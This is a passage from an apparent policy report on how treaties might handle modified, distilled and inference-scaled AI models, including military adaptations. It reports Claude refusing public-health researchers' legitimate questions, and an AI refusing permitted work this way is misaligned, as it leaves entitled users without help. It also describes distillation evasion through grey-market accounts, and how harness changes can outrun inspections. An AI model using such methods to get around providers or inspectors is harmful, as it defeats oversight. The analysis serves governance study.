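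Chinese scholars also allege a double standard. Fudan University notes that American universities built the models Alpaca and Vicuna with data from OpenAI's GPT models, and that the American company Cursor built Composer 2 on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. The university examples are a fair comparison, at least in technique. Cursor, however, fine-tuned weights that Moonshot had published, which leaves a much clearer link between the two models. Fudan University also credits Chinese companies with advances in network design that they couldn't have copied from answers. This is a good reply to the claim that distillation explains everything, but a company can design its own network and still train it on another model's outputs.

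### The American response

On 23 April 2026, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy accused foreign entities based mainly in China of industrial-scale distillation in a memorandum, NSTM-4. According to Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum*, the memorandum commits the government to share information with American AI companies, help them coordinate, develop best practices with them, and explore ways to hold foreign actors accountable. It says that distilled models don't fully replicate the originals but perform comparably on selected benchmarks at lower cost. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* quotes its warning that developers who build on "such fragile foundations" should have little confidence in the results.

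A day earlier, the House Foreign Affairs Committee had unanimously approved the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. The bill would give the executive branch 180 days to identify which entities had extracted abilities from American models and which had supplied the fraudulent accounts. According to Just Security, officials would publish a list of the offenders and vote on whether to add them to the Entity List, the Commerce Department's trade blacklist. The president could also choose to freeze their property. *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms*, in The Straits Times, describes a draft that covers entities in China and Russia.

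Enforcement has lagged behind the accusations. According to *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026), the administration held back in June from adding more than 100 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, to the Entity List to avoid tension with Beijing. In July, the Treasury secretary threatened sanctions. China warned of countermeasures in September, according to *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026). *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) found in mid-October that the government had still put no company on the list over distillation. The bill had apparently not become law by mid-November, when *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) urged its passage.

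### What providers can do

Providers look for distillation across many accounts, because a single request usually looks harmless. Anthropic says the signs are very large volumes of repetitive prompts aimed at a few valuable skills. Anthropic and other providers also check customers' identities, ban linked accounts together, and hide or summarise the model's reasoning so that what customers see is less useful for training another model. The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend subtly changing the answers given to suspected distillers.

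These measures seem to work partly. Anthropic claims that early evidence showed new safeguards cut the data harvested by distillers by 90% to 99%, IBTimes UK reports. No outsider has confirmed the figure, and the company can't measure traffic it fails to recognise. The same article cites sources who said the restrictions pushed the Chinese laboratories towards OpenAI. Providers could respond by sharing what they detect, but Just Security reports that uncertainty about competition law has limited such sharing.

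### Is a distilled student a derivative?

An inspector who has both files can compare a fine-tuned model's weights with those of the model it started from, but a distilled student need not share any weights with its teacher. The student's developer may also be in another state, and may have mixed the outputs of many teachers. Existing law offers treaty drafters little help. American providers' terms restrict the use of outputs to train competing models, but those terms are contracts with customers. Fudan University finds no clear precedent on whether distilling a competitor's model infringes intellectual property rights.

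If a treaty excludes students from its definition of a derivative, the ministry can move much of the declared model's ability into a new model that the agency has no right to see. If the treaty instead counted every student, however little it learned from a covered model, it would cover an enormous number of harmless systems. A Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, described in The Straits Times, found distillation in universities, manufacturing policy and a food-delivery company's research. American laboratories routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions. Developers also train on the outputs of students, and on web pages that AI systems helped to write, so it is unclear where the rule would stop applying. It would also miss any student trained in a state outside the treaty.

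Drafters could limit the rule to students that took more than a set share of their training data from a covered teacher. The result would depend on which training data counts. The 32 billion tokens in the example are only 0.2% of the student's training data if its 15 trillion pre-training tokens count, but could be all of it if only post-training counts. In the s1 experiment, 1,000 examples were enough for a large gain. A developer could also stay under the limit by using several teachers. NSA, CISA and FBI list twelve models from four American companies as DeepSeek's sources, and with equal amounts from each, no teacher would supply more than about 8% of the copied data. Counting the data from all covered teachers together would prevent this. But the share would still leave out a teacher that only graded the student's work, and inspectors would depend on the developer's own records unless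 tests of the student could reveal its teachers.

A treaty could regulate access to the teacher model instead of classifying students. Providers are easy to identify, they keep logs, and they can limit how much any customer collects. But Uren describes a profitable grey market in which intermediaries obtain accounts in bulk, supply false identities and sell logs of other people's conversations to model developers. He thinks an outright ban on access would probably stop distillation only by stopping everyone from using the models. Access rules also can't control who uses a model whose weights are public.

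These defenses also don't work against the ministry, which runs the teacher on its own network and so has no provider to deceive. It can use the teacher's full output probabilities as well as its text. The ministry also controls the only logs, so the agency could enforce a limit on the declared model's output only if it had its own way to measure that output.

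## What can extra computing at the time of use add?

A ministry can get better results from a model without training it further by using more computation each time it runs the model. The gains can be large in mathematics, puzzles and hacking, where a program can check the answer, but they are close to zero on some other tests. A rule that counts only training compute does not account for these gains.

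### Ways to use more compute with the same weights

The simplest way to use extra computing is to let the model reason for longer. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, and each extra token takes the example model another 4 × 10¹¹ FLOP. Operators usually control the length of reasoning through a setting or a token limit.

An operator can also have the model try the same task many times and keep the best result. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is:

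1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt has a 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 20 independent attempts succeeds is about 64%. To benefit, the operator needs a way to recognise a successful attempt, such as a test that shows whether a program works, because picking one of the 20 results at random would still be right only 5% of the time. In practice, attempts are rarely independent, because a model that lacks a necessary idea will tend to fail every time.

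Engineers can also improve the software around the model, called a harness or scaffold. It can give the model tools such as a command line, store its notes, and summarise earlier work when a long task exceeds the amount of text the model can process at once. Some harnesses let the model split a task among many copies of itself working in parallel.

Search software greatly improved the play of AlphaGo Zero, Google DeepMind's program for the board game Go. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, reports that the program's final network had a rating of 3,055 when it chose moves directly, roughly the level of a human professional. With software that searched through possible continuations, the same network reached an estimated 5,185, far above any human player. Go is unusually well suited to search because it has fixed rules and a clear winner.

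Higher token use doesn't always mean an operator is getting better performance from a model. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* points out that models also use more compute because people now give them larger tasks. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that the minimum number of tokens needed for success grew with the time a human would take, across 289 software and hacking tasks. A ministry with tasks that take humans a long time therefore needs a large token budget just to find out whether the model can do them.

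### What tests with fixed weights have found

Better software can raise a score while reducing the compute used. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes a September 2026 test on unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules and goals the player has to work out. Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard harness, which carried forward only the notes the model chose to keep. It scored 99.9% with a harness that preserved its hidden reasoning between requests and condensed long conversations. The second run cost about $19,000, compared with $26,000 for the first. On games it solved with both harnesses at the same reasoning setting, Astra used 49% fewer tokens in total with the second harness. A rule that counted inference compute would therefore have missed this gain too. OpenAI had reported in July 2026, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*,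 that the same two features tripled the score of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

Longer reasoning also helped Astra under the standard harness. Its score rose from 17.5% at the "low" setting to 62.7% at the maximum, while the cost of the whole test fell from $38,000 to $26,000, probably because better planning saved moves. However, Astra scored 35.2% with reasoning switched off, which was higher than its score at "low".

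In mathematics, larger budgets led to more solutions, but the extra solutions were expensive. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a test of five models on 68 unsolved problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. Each model had to write a computer-checkable proof or disproof for no more than $300 per problem. Astra solved two and the other models none. Epoch AI then ran Astra again with larger budgets and different setups, which brought its total to five problems solved at least once. All the attempts together cost over $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the original run.

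Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, conclude that "spending more finds more". Part of their evidence came from mistakenly metering Astra at another model's lower prices, which let the original run spend about $550 per problem. Astra solved a third problem in that run for $405. However, the successful attempts cost less than $5,000 in all, and nearly all the rest of the money went on failed attempts. Astra made 172 attempts at 56 of the other problems without solving any. Some of those problems may have needed a better model or a different approach, since Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 by 29 October.

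The results on hacking matter more for a defence ministry. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, success rates rose by roughly the same number of percentage points each time the token budget doubled. About 8% of the tasks became solvable only when the budget was raised from 10 million to 50 million tokens. An attempt with the 50-million limit cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. AISI gives the illustrative example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens and might reach 30% at 50 million. That is a little over five points per doubling, so the next five points would take roughly another 50 million tokens per attempt, and the five after that another 100 million.

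McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, extended this work to other subjects. They tested six models with far more tokens than evaluators usually allow and let them submit repeated answers. The average gains above the usual limit varied greatly:

| Test | Usual token limit | Limit in the study | Gain, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
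| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains in software engineering were small partly because the usual limits were already high. The mathematics figure is uncertain because it comes from only twelve problems. The study also credited a model if any of its submissions was correct, which is more generous than real use, where someone has to choose one answer.

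McFadyen and colleagues also included AISI's hacking results for models released between April 2025 and April 2026. On 71 short hacking tasks, all ten models' scores were still rising at 50 million tokens. A harder test simulated a 32-step attack on a company network and allowed up to 100 million tokens. AISI found that the score of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was still rising at that limit, while a later version in McFadyen and colleagues' study levelled off at a high score. The simulated networks lacked security features found in real ones, so these results apply most directly to weakly defended targets.

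### One billion tokens a day

Suppose that the ministry runs the example model on one billion tokens a day, counting both what it reads and what it writes:

10⁹ × (4 × 10¹¹) = 4 × 10²⁰ FLOP

| Activity | FLOP | Equivalent days of use |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on 200 million tokens | 2.4 × 10²⁰ | 0.6 |
| One day of use | 4 × 10²⁰ | 1 |
| One year of use | 1.5 × 10²³ | 365 |
| Original training | 4.8 × 10²⁵ | 120,000 |

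By mid-afternoon each day, the ministry has used more compute than in the whole fine-tuning run, but at this rate, matching the original training would take about 329 years. The daily work occupies 23 to 94 H100s around the clock if the chips run at 5% to 20% of peak speed, the range Denain and Wu assume for reinforcement learning.

A billion tokens is enough to read 500,000 reports of 2,000 tokens each, or to make 20 hacking attempts at AISI's limit of 50 million tokens per attempt. (The formula probably overstates the compute for hacking, because an agent rereads much of the same text at each step and software can reuse some earlier calculations.) The ministry therefore has to choose between covering many tasks and using more compute on each of a few. Ord makes the same point about newly trained models, noting that if each task takes 100 times as much inference compute, the same chips can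 handle only 1% as many.

### Does this break training thresholds?

Ord argues that inference scaling threatens the whole approach of regulating models by training compute. He offers a rule of thumb in which each tenfold increase in inference compute is worth 0.7 of a tenfold increase in pre-training:

effective powers of ten = powers of ten in pre-training + 0.7 × powers of ten in extra inference

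At this exchange rate, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP and run with 10,000 times the usual inference compute would perform like one trained with almost 10²⁷ FLOP. The example model, run with 100 times the usual inference compute, would perform like one trained with about 1.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP. The exchange rate comes from research published in 2021 and 2023, before today's reasoning models, and Ord warns against relying on it too heavily.

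Regulators could try to count inference compute as well as training compute. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) favours including it in any measure of performance, because a developer can trade one kind for the other. Pistillo and Villalobos propose converting unusually high inference compute per request into an equivalent amount of training compute and adding it to the total. They estimate that 100 to 1,000 times more inference usually replaces about 100 times more training. Ord objects that current thresholds regulate "dangerous objects, not dangerous uses of objects", whereas a combined threshold would depend on how someone runs the model. He suggests a lower training threshold for models that developers have trained to benefit from long reasoning, but admits that this would make the rule more complicated and less clear.

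Neither proposal would change much for the example model, which is already above the threshold. But the agency's assessment may be out of date as soon as the ministry uses more computing on each task. If the inspectors test the model at 2 million tokens per attempt and the ministry runs it at 50 million, the test results could greatly understate what the model can do. The ministry could also improve its harness after the inspection without changing the weights that the state declared.

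### Diminishing returns and answers that nobody can check

MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* replies that extra inference brings diminishing returns and that performance stops rising past a certain number of tokens. METR (2026), an American organisation that tests AI models, thinks AI agents gain less from extra spending than people do on most tasks today, but says this could change. AISI's results support the claim about diminishing returns, since a constant gain per doubling of inference means that each equal improvement takes twice as much extra inference as the last.

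The evidence for a fixed ceiling is weaker. MIRI's trend line averages the ten best models at each token budget, so it partly reflects differences between models. McFadyen and colleagues held each model fixed and found that on the mathematics test the two oldest models levelled off early, while later ones generally continued to improve. Ord also expected developers to raise these limits. A treaty based on today's ceiling would need a new one with each generation of models.

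The need to check answers is a more durable limit. According to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can actually do*, extra compute helps most where agents can verify their own work, such as by running code or testing an exploit, and very little where feedback is missing or late. On Humanity's Last Exam, McFadyen and colleagues found that repeated answers added 25 percentage points when the software showed the model whether each one was correct, but only 9 when it didn't.

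Among military tasks, hacking fits these conditions best, because an agent can usually see whether it has gained access, but failed attempts against a real network may alert its defenders. Software can simulate whether a supply plan meets its deadlines, but it can't confirm that the enemy will behave as the simulation assumes. An intelligence analyst may wait months to learn whether a judgement was right, or never find out. More compute would let the ministry process more reports, but none of these experiments tested whether longer reasoning would improve its assessments.

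### How visible is heavy use?

Running a model at very large scale takes too many chips to hide easily. At a trillion tokens a day, the ministry would need between 23,000 and 94,000 H100s, and in 120 days it would use as much compute as the original training. The weights are worth less to a state that lacks such capacity. Ord makes a similar point about thieves, who would still have to pay to run a stolen model.

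A dozen servers with eight chips each would be enough to handle a billion tokens a day. That is more hardware than the short fine-tuning run needed, and the ministry would have to keep it running, so inspectors would have more time to find it. But it is tiny compared with a frontier training site. Ord adds that operators can spread inference across many locations much more easily than training.

The ministry could also use the developer's commercial data centres. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* cites a report that inference takes about four times as much compute as training. If that holds for the example model, its customers will use about 1.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and a year of the ministry's work would add less than 0.1% to that. Cloud companies could check who their customers are, but Ansari notes that this is harder for inference than for training. A training customer usually books a large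 block of chips for a long time, while inference customers send huge numbers of small requests, many of them automated.

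## What military versions of commercial models are on record?

Since 2024, American defence and intelligence agencies have run commercial AI models on closed networks, and Anthropic has supplied them with versions made for national security work. Chinese military researchers have adapted models whose weights anyone can download. News reports often run together three different activities:

- running a standard model on a classified network, where it reads secret documents but its weights stay the same
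- supplying a version that the developer has tuned for government users
- training a model on classified data, so that secret material changes the weights

There is good evidence that American agencies run standard models on classified networks and receive tuned versions. Public sources show that the Pentagon plans to train language models on classified data, but not whether it has done so.

### Standard models on classified networks

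Bloomberg reported in May 2024 that Microsoft had set up OpenAI's GPT-4 for American intelligence agencies on a cloud system disconnected from the internet. About 10,000 people could in principle use it. Microsoft described the model as static, meaning it could read users' files but did not learn from them, which kept secrets out of the weights. The deployment therefore took no new training compute.

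American intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in November 2024 through Palantir, a data-analysis company that hosted it on Amazon's cloud. The date comes from a federal court's March 2026 preliminary injunction ruling in Anthropic's lawsuit against the Pentagon. TechSpot, a technology news site, reports that Claude became one of the few commercial models available for classified work, largely through Palantir's Maven platform, and that the military used it during the conflict with Iran and in the operation against the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro.

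On 1 May 2026, the Pentagon announced agreements with seven companies to put their systems on its classified networks. Noury, in Military Times, lists them as SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services; TechSpot also includes Oracle. The agreements cover networks at Impact Levels 6 and 7, the Pentagon's grades for cloud systems that handle classified data. The Pentagon wants to use the companies' systems to combine data, understand situations better and support decisions in complex operations.

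The agreements cover different kinds of product. Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle supply their own models and the computers that models run on. Nvidia's agreement centres on its Nemotron models, which are open, so the Pentagon can inspect them and modify them for a particular military use. It could fine-tune them without Nvidia's help, and Nvidia might never find out. Reflection, a start-up that also works on open models, had not released one when it signed.

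### Versions tuned for government

The Pentagon has used Claude Gov, a set of models that Anthropic makes for national security customers, since March 2025. Anthropic announced the models that June and said they refused less often when given classified material and were better at understanding intelligence documents and certain languages. It gave no figures for their training.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest public description of how Claude Gov operates. The commercial version of Claude has three layers of protection: training that shapes the model's behaviour, software that detects harmful activity and sometimes intervenes, and a usage policy. In Claude Gov, the software gives each prompt a risk score but can't intervene, and Anthropic can't see the scores. As of January 2026, the usage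 policy for the Pentagon's suppliers allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

An incident in 2025 shows why an agency might want a tuned version. The commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the American public health agency. The agency's staff had the expertise to use the answers, but a safeguard designed for the general public prevented the model from giving them. Anthropic then worked with the government and other companies to make the model usable for the agency's work.

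In July 2025, the Pentagon gave Google, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI prototype contracts worth up to $200 million each. Albon (2025) reported in *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* that the companies were to develop "agentic" workflows, in which a model carries out a series of steps towards a goal. The Pentagon didn't say which missions the work would support.

More details emerged in September 2026, after The Intercept, an American news site, sued for the contract papers. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes more than 400 pages, many heavily redacted. The companies agreed to build prototypes to "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making" in areas from logistics and intelligence to "warfighting". According to Biddle, these prototypes became the basis for the tools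 now on the Pentagon's classified networks. The released papers include only OpenAI's contract for such a deployment, and The Intercept was still waiting for the other companies' contracts.

Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, found a clause seeking "minimal refusal rates" in an updated contract labelled P00003, which suggests that the Pentagon wanted a model that would rarely refuse its requests. A separate document that OpenAI and the government signed on 6 February 2026 indicates that OpenAI agreed that day to an expanded version of P00003.

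OpenAI and the Pentagon deny agreeing to the clause. OpenAI's spokesperson said the released document appeared to be an earlier draft, that the company had rejected the wording, and that the Pentagon had removed it from the final contract. However, The Intercept had asked only for final documents, and none of those it received was marked as a draft. A Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon first confirmed that the document was the signed version. Hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer withdrew the confirmation and said the Pentagon needed more time to investigate.

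The documents don't settle which version the parties signed. But if OpenAI's account is correct, the Pentagon did propose the clause, so both sides' versions support the narrower claim that the Pentagon asked for a model with few refusals. The request doesn't establish that OpenAI trained one, because a company could also reduce refusals without fine-tuning the weights, by changing the model's standing instructions or switching off a filter that runs alongside it.

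The same uncertainty applies to ChatGPT Mil and Grok for Government, which the Pentagon added to its GenAI.mil platform on 31 August 2026. The platform opened in December 2025 with a government version of Google's Gemini. Both new products have approval for Impact Level 5, which covers sensitive but unclassified data, according to *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026). The Pentagon expects staff to use ChatGPT Mil for work that involves many documents, such as planning, policy, logistics and administration.

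TechRadar's *Pentagon launches ChatGPT and Grok models tailored to 'warfighter needs'* calls the products custom variants and reports that 1.7 million of the Pentagon's 3 million staff already use the platform. But the Pentagon's announcement, as Vincent quotes it, describes chat, files, projects and a "familiar commercial experience". These are features of the software around a model, so ChatGPT Mil could have all of them and still run on the same weights as the public version.

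Officials' experiences also vary. In *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026), one official said that staff had to run their work through AI before bringing it to the official's office. Another said they could do in 20 minutes with Claude on a home computer what took four hours on government systems, partly because GenAI.mil didn't let them build agents or connect a model to email. This suggests that the software around a model can limit its military usefulness as much as its training does.

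### The dispute with Anthropic

The most detailed evidence about who controls a model after delivery comes from a dispute over Claude's usage policy. In autumn 2025, the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil. The Pentagon demanded that Anthropic remove every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most restrictions but kept the bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that surveillance law did not account for what AI makes possible.

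Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic on 24 February 2026 to accept the Pentagon's terms within three days. He threatened to designate the company a "supply chain risk" if it refused, a label that lets the government exclude a supplier from sensitive systems. He also raised the possibility of using the Defense Production Act to force the company to provide Claude without restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, and the Pentagon formally issued the designation in early March under two laws.

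A Pentagon memorandum justified the decision partly by claiming that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. But the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found it undisputed that Anthropic can't access, alter or shut down the model after providing it to the Pentagon or a main contractor. Anthropic can't see the Pentagon's prompts either. To change the model, Anthropic has to train a replacement, which the Pentagon and the cloud companies test before approving it for use. Anthropic doesn't run or supervise those tests.

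The court also described the usage policy as a "purely contractual limit" that Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing. An international agency therefore couldn't learn how the Pentagon uses Claude Gov by asking Anthropic for logs. However, Anthropic's lack of access doesn't show whether the Pentagon can modify the model.

OpenAI may have kept more control under its own agreement with the Pentagon, which it announced at the height of the dispute with Anthropic. OpenAI and the Pentagon reportedly agreed on a "safety layer", which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, dismissed as "safety theater" in an internal memo quoted in the court order. Amodei was writing about a rival during the dispute, so his description is weak evidence of how OpenAI's safeguards work.

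On 27 August 2026, the California court ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising its policies, and that the company did not meet the definition of a supply chain risk under one of the two laws. But on 25 September, the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one.

The appeals court considered influence through training sufficient. The majority thought the way Anthropic trained Claude could constrain military operations even if the company had no access afterwards, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026). Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the government had by then dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov once deployed, and that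 the court also relied on the possibility that Anthropic could supply updates.

Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the court's evidence for this risk included Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency and the Pentagon's fear that a refusal during an operation could lead to deaths. If that agency was the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the example involved the commercial model and is weak evidence about Claude Gov. The dissenting judge would have required malicious intent, as the California court did under the other law.

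On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The request still appeared to be undecided on 20 November, when Morse predicted that the court would probably grant it (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*). The California ruling still blocks the wider measures against Anthropic, but the appeals court's decision lets the Pentagon exclude Claude from its contracts.

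Vincent reports that by 10 September the Pentagon had moved about 90% of its classified work from Claude to other models, including everything on Maven, and that officials expected to finish by the end of the month. Emil Michael, the official in charge of the change, said that Maven's users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found Grok much faster than both. A declaration that named the model behind a military system could therefore be out of date within months, even if nobody had changed any weights.

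### Training on classified data

In March 2026, MIT Technology Review, citing an American defence official, reported that the Pentagon was planning to let AI companies train military versions of their models on classified data (summarised in The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*). Models on classified networks could already answer questions about secret documents, for instance when analysing targets in Iran, but the plan would also put surveillance reports and battlefield assessments into the training data.

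The training would take place in accredited data centres, where a copy of a company's model would be combined with the classified data. The Pentagon would still own the data, and company employees would see it only in rare cases and with security clearance. The official said the Pentagon would first test how well the models performed after training on unclassified material, such as commercial satellite images. According to MIT Technology Review, earlier contracts covered only older image-recognition models and commercially available data.

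By November 2026, apparently no one had publicly confirmed that this training had started. That is weak evidence that it hadn't, because the Pentagon could keep both the training and its results secret. A lack of compute probably hadn't delayed it, since a short training run on text needs very little. Officials would still have to decide who may use the model, because users might extract information from reports they aren't cleared to read. A retrieval system can check each user's clearance before returning a document, but training mixes the contents of many documents into one set of weights.

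The Guardian, with the magazines +972 and Local Call, reported in March 2025 that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, had trained a language model on large numbers of intercepted Palestinian conversations and messages. The model was still in training in late 2024, and it was unclear whether the unit had put it to use. The case shows that an intelligence agency has tried training a model on secret material, but not that it adapted a frontier model that a company had declared to anyone.

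### China's use of open models

ChatBIT is the best-known Chinese example. Reuters reported in November 2024 that researchers at several Chinese institutions, including the People's Liberation Army's Academy of Military Science, had built it on an early 13-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama. They trained it on about 100,000 records of military dialogue so that it could gather intelligence and support operational decisions. If each record had 1,000 tokens, one training pass over them would take about 8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, or one six-millionth of the example model's training compute.

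The researchers claimed that ChatBIT outperformed some models that were about 90% as capable as GPT-4. Their paper did not make clear how they measured this, and 100,000 records is a small dataset, so the claim deserves caution. ChatBIT is better evidence of how easily a military institute can adapt a foreign model than of how well the adapted model performs. Meta's licence prohibited military use, and the company said the researchers had no authorisation, but it could not withdraw weights they had already downloaded. Days after the report, Meta said it would let American defence and intelligence agencies use Llama.

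Later evidence mostly concerns Chinese models. In October 2025, Reuters reported on a review of hundreds of research papers, patents and procurement records. About a dozen tenders the Chinese military issued that year mentioned DeepSeek, while only one mentioned Alibaba's Qwen. The state-owned arms maker Norinco had also presented a military vehicle that it said used DeepSeek's technology to do support tasks without a driver. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University claimed their DeepSeek-based system assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, a job they said would take human planners 48 hours.

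A tender shows that a military unit wanted a product, a patent shows that someone claims to have designed one, and a company's presentation may exaggerate what its product can do. None of these records shows that soldiers use the system. The speed the Xi'an researchers claimed also doesn't show whether the assessments were correct.

A senior American official told Reuters in June 2025 that DeepSeek had willingly supported China's military and intelligence services. The official said procurement records for the military and its suppliers mentioned the company more than 150 times, but Reuters could not verify that figure. The military can adapt DeepSeek's published models without the company's cooperation, but that cooperation would matter if the military wanted unpublished models or help from the company's engineers.

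C4ISRNET's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems* (2026) reports that Chinese military researchers have also used models from OpenAI and Anthropic, which they can't download, to train their own defence systems. Neither company could see what the researchers did with the distilled models.

### Who holds the weights?

The cases differ in where the weights are, who can modify them and what the developer can see:

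| Model | Where the weights run | Who can change them | What the developer can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 for US intelligence (2024) | Microsoft cloud with no internet connection | Not public | Not public |
| Claude Gov (from 2025) | Systems of the Pentagon and its contractors | Not Anthropic, after delivery; the customer's ability is not public | No prompts or risk scores |
| ChatGPT Mil and Grok for Government (2026) | GenAI.mil, for unclassified work | Not public | Not public |
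| Nvidia's open models (2026 agreement) | Pentagon classified networks | Anyone with a copy | Nothing, unless the user shares it |
| ChatBIT (2024) | The researchers' own systems | The researchers | Nothing, unless they share it |
| DeepSeek or Qwen, downloaded by a military unit | The unit's own systems | The unit | Nothing, unless the unit shares it |

American announcements and court papers show that agencies have used commercial models in real operations, but not how much compute or data went into the special versions. Chinese researchers sometimes name the base model and describe the training data, but leave it unclear whether anyone uses the resulting model. An outside analyst can therefore estimate the training compute for ChatBIT, but has no comparable basis for estimating Claude Gov's.

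Governments have been fairly open about wanting models adapted for military work. The Pentagon announced its contracts and issued press releases about its new products, though it withheld the technical details. No treaty with a compute threshold is in force, so none of this breached one. This record also doesn't show how a government would behave under such a treaty, since neither the United States nor China has had to decide whether to declare an adapted model to foreign inspectors.

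## How do existing rules and draft treaties treat modified models?

Neither the laws compared here nor MIRI's draft treaty would require anyone to report the ministry's fine-tuning run. The run takes 2.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP, and the lowest compute threshold any of these texts sets for further training is 10²² FLOP. Some of them also exclude military activity, so they wouldn't cover the ministry's run even if it used far more compute. An earlier draft treaty would forbid the run, but only because it would ban the example model itself.

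Existing rules and draft treaties differ on whether fine-tuning counts towards the compute threshold, whether a modified model is subject to the same obligations as the original, whether anyone controls the weights, and whether the rules apply to the military.

### The AI Act

Recital 111 of the AI Act, which Pistillo and Villalobos quote, counts fine-tuning before deployment towards the Act's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. The example model passed this threshold in its original training, so its developer must assess and reduce systemic risks and protect the model against cyberattack. The security duty is aimed at theft and does not stop the company from giving the ministry a copy.

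Lighter duties, such as documentation, start at a lower threshold of 10²³ FLOP. Above it, a model that generates language, or makes images or video from text, counts as general-purpose, according to the European Commission's *Learn more about guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*.

The duties that follow a modification depend on who made it. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) explains that when the original company fine-tunes its model, or someone does so on its behalf, the result is legally still the same model, even if the model was already on the market. The company's existing obligations continue. The European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that anyone else who modifies the model becomes a provider, with their own obligations, only if the modification uses more than one third of the original model's training compute.

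For the example model, one third of the original training compute is 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 67,000 times the ministry's run. A run that large would cost roughly $20 million to $90 million at the chip prices that Denain and Wu assume. The ministry's version therefore doesn't carry the original model's obligations, even though it builds on the original's compute. According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27*, a ministry that doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it would use one third of 10²⁵ FLOP instead. That is still 14,000 times the ministry's run.

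The underlying test is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* calls the one-third figure an indicative criterion, which leaves some room to argue that a smaller run has made a significant change. Pistillo and Villalobos, for example, cite a method that greatly improved a model's results on practical tasks with 0.1% to 1% of its pre-training compute.

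A modifier that crosses the threshold has to document only the compute and data it added. But if the model poses a systemic risk, the modifier takes on all the duties for such models, including notifying the Commission, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*.

None of this would help an inspector at the ministry, because whether the Act covers AI systems depends on their purpose. Article 2(3) excludes systems that are marketed, put into service or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The exclusion applies "with or without modification" and to any kind of organisation, so it covers private contractors as well as ministries. The company's civilian model stays under the Act because it also serves ordinary customers. Under Recital 24, a military system comes back under the Act if someone uses it for civilian purposes,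 even temporarily.

### American law and the Council of Europe

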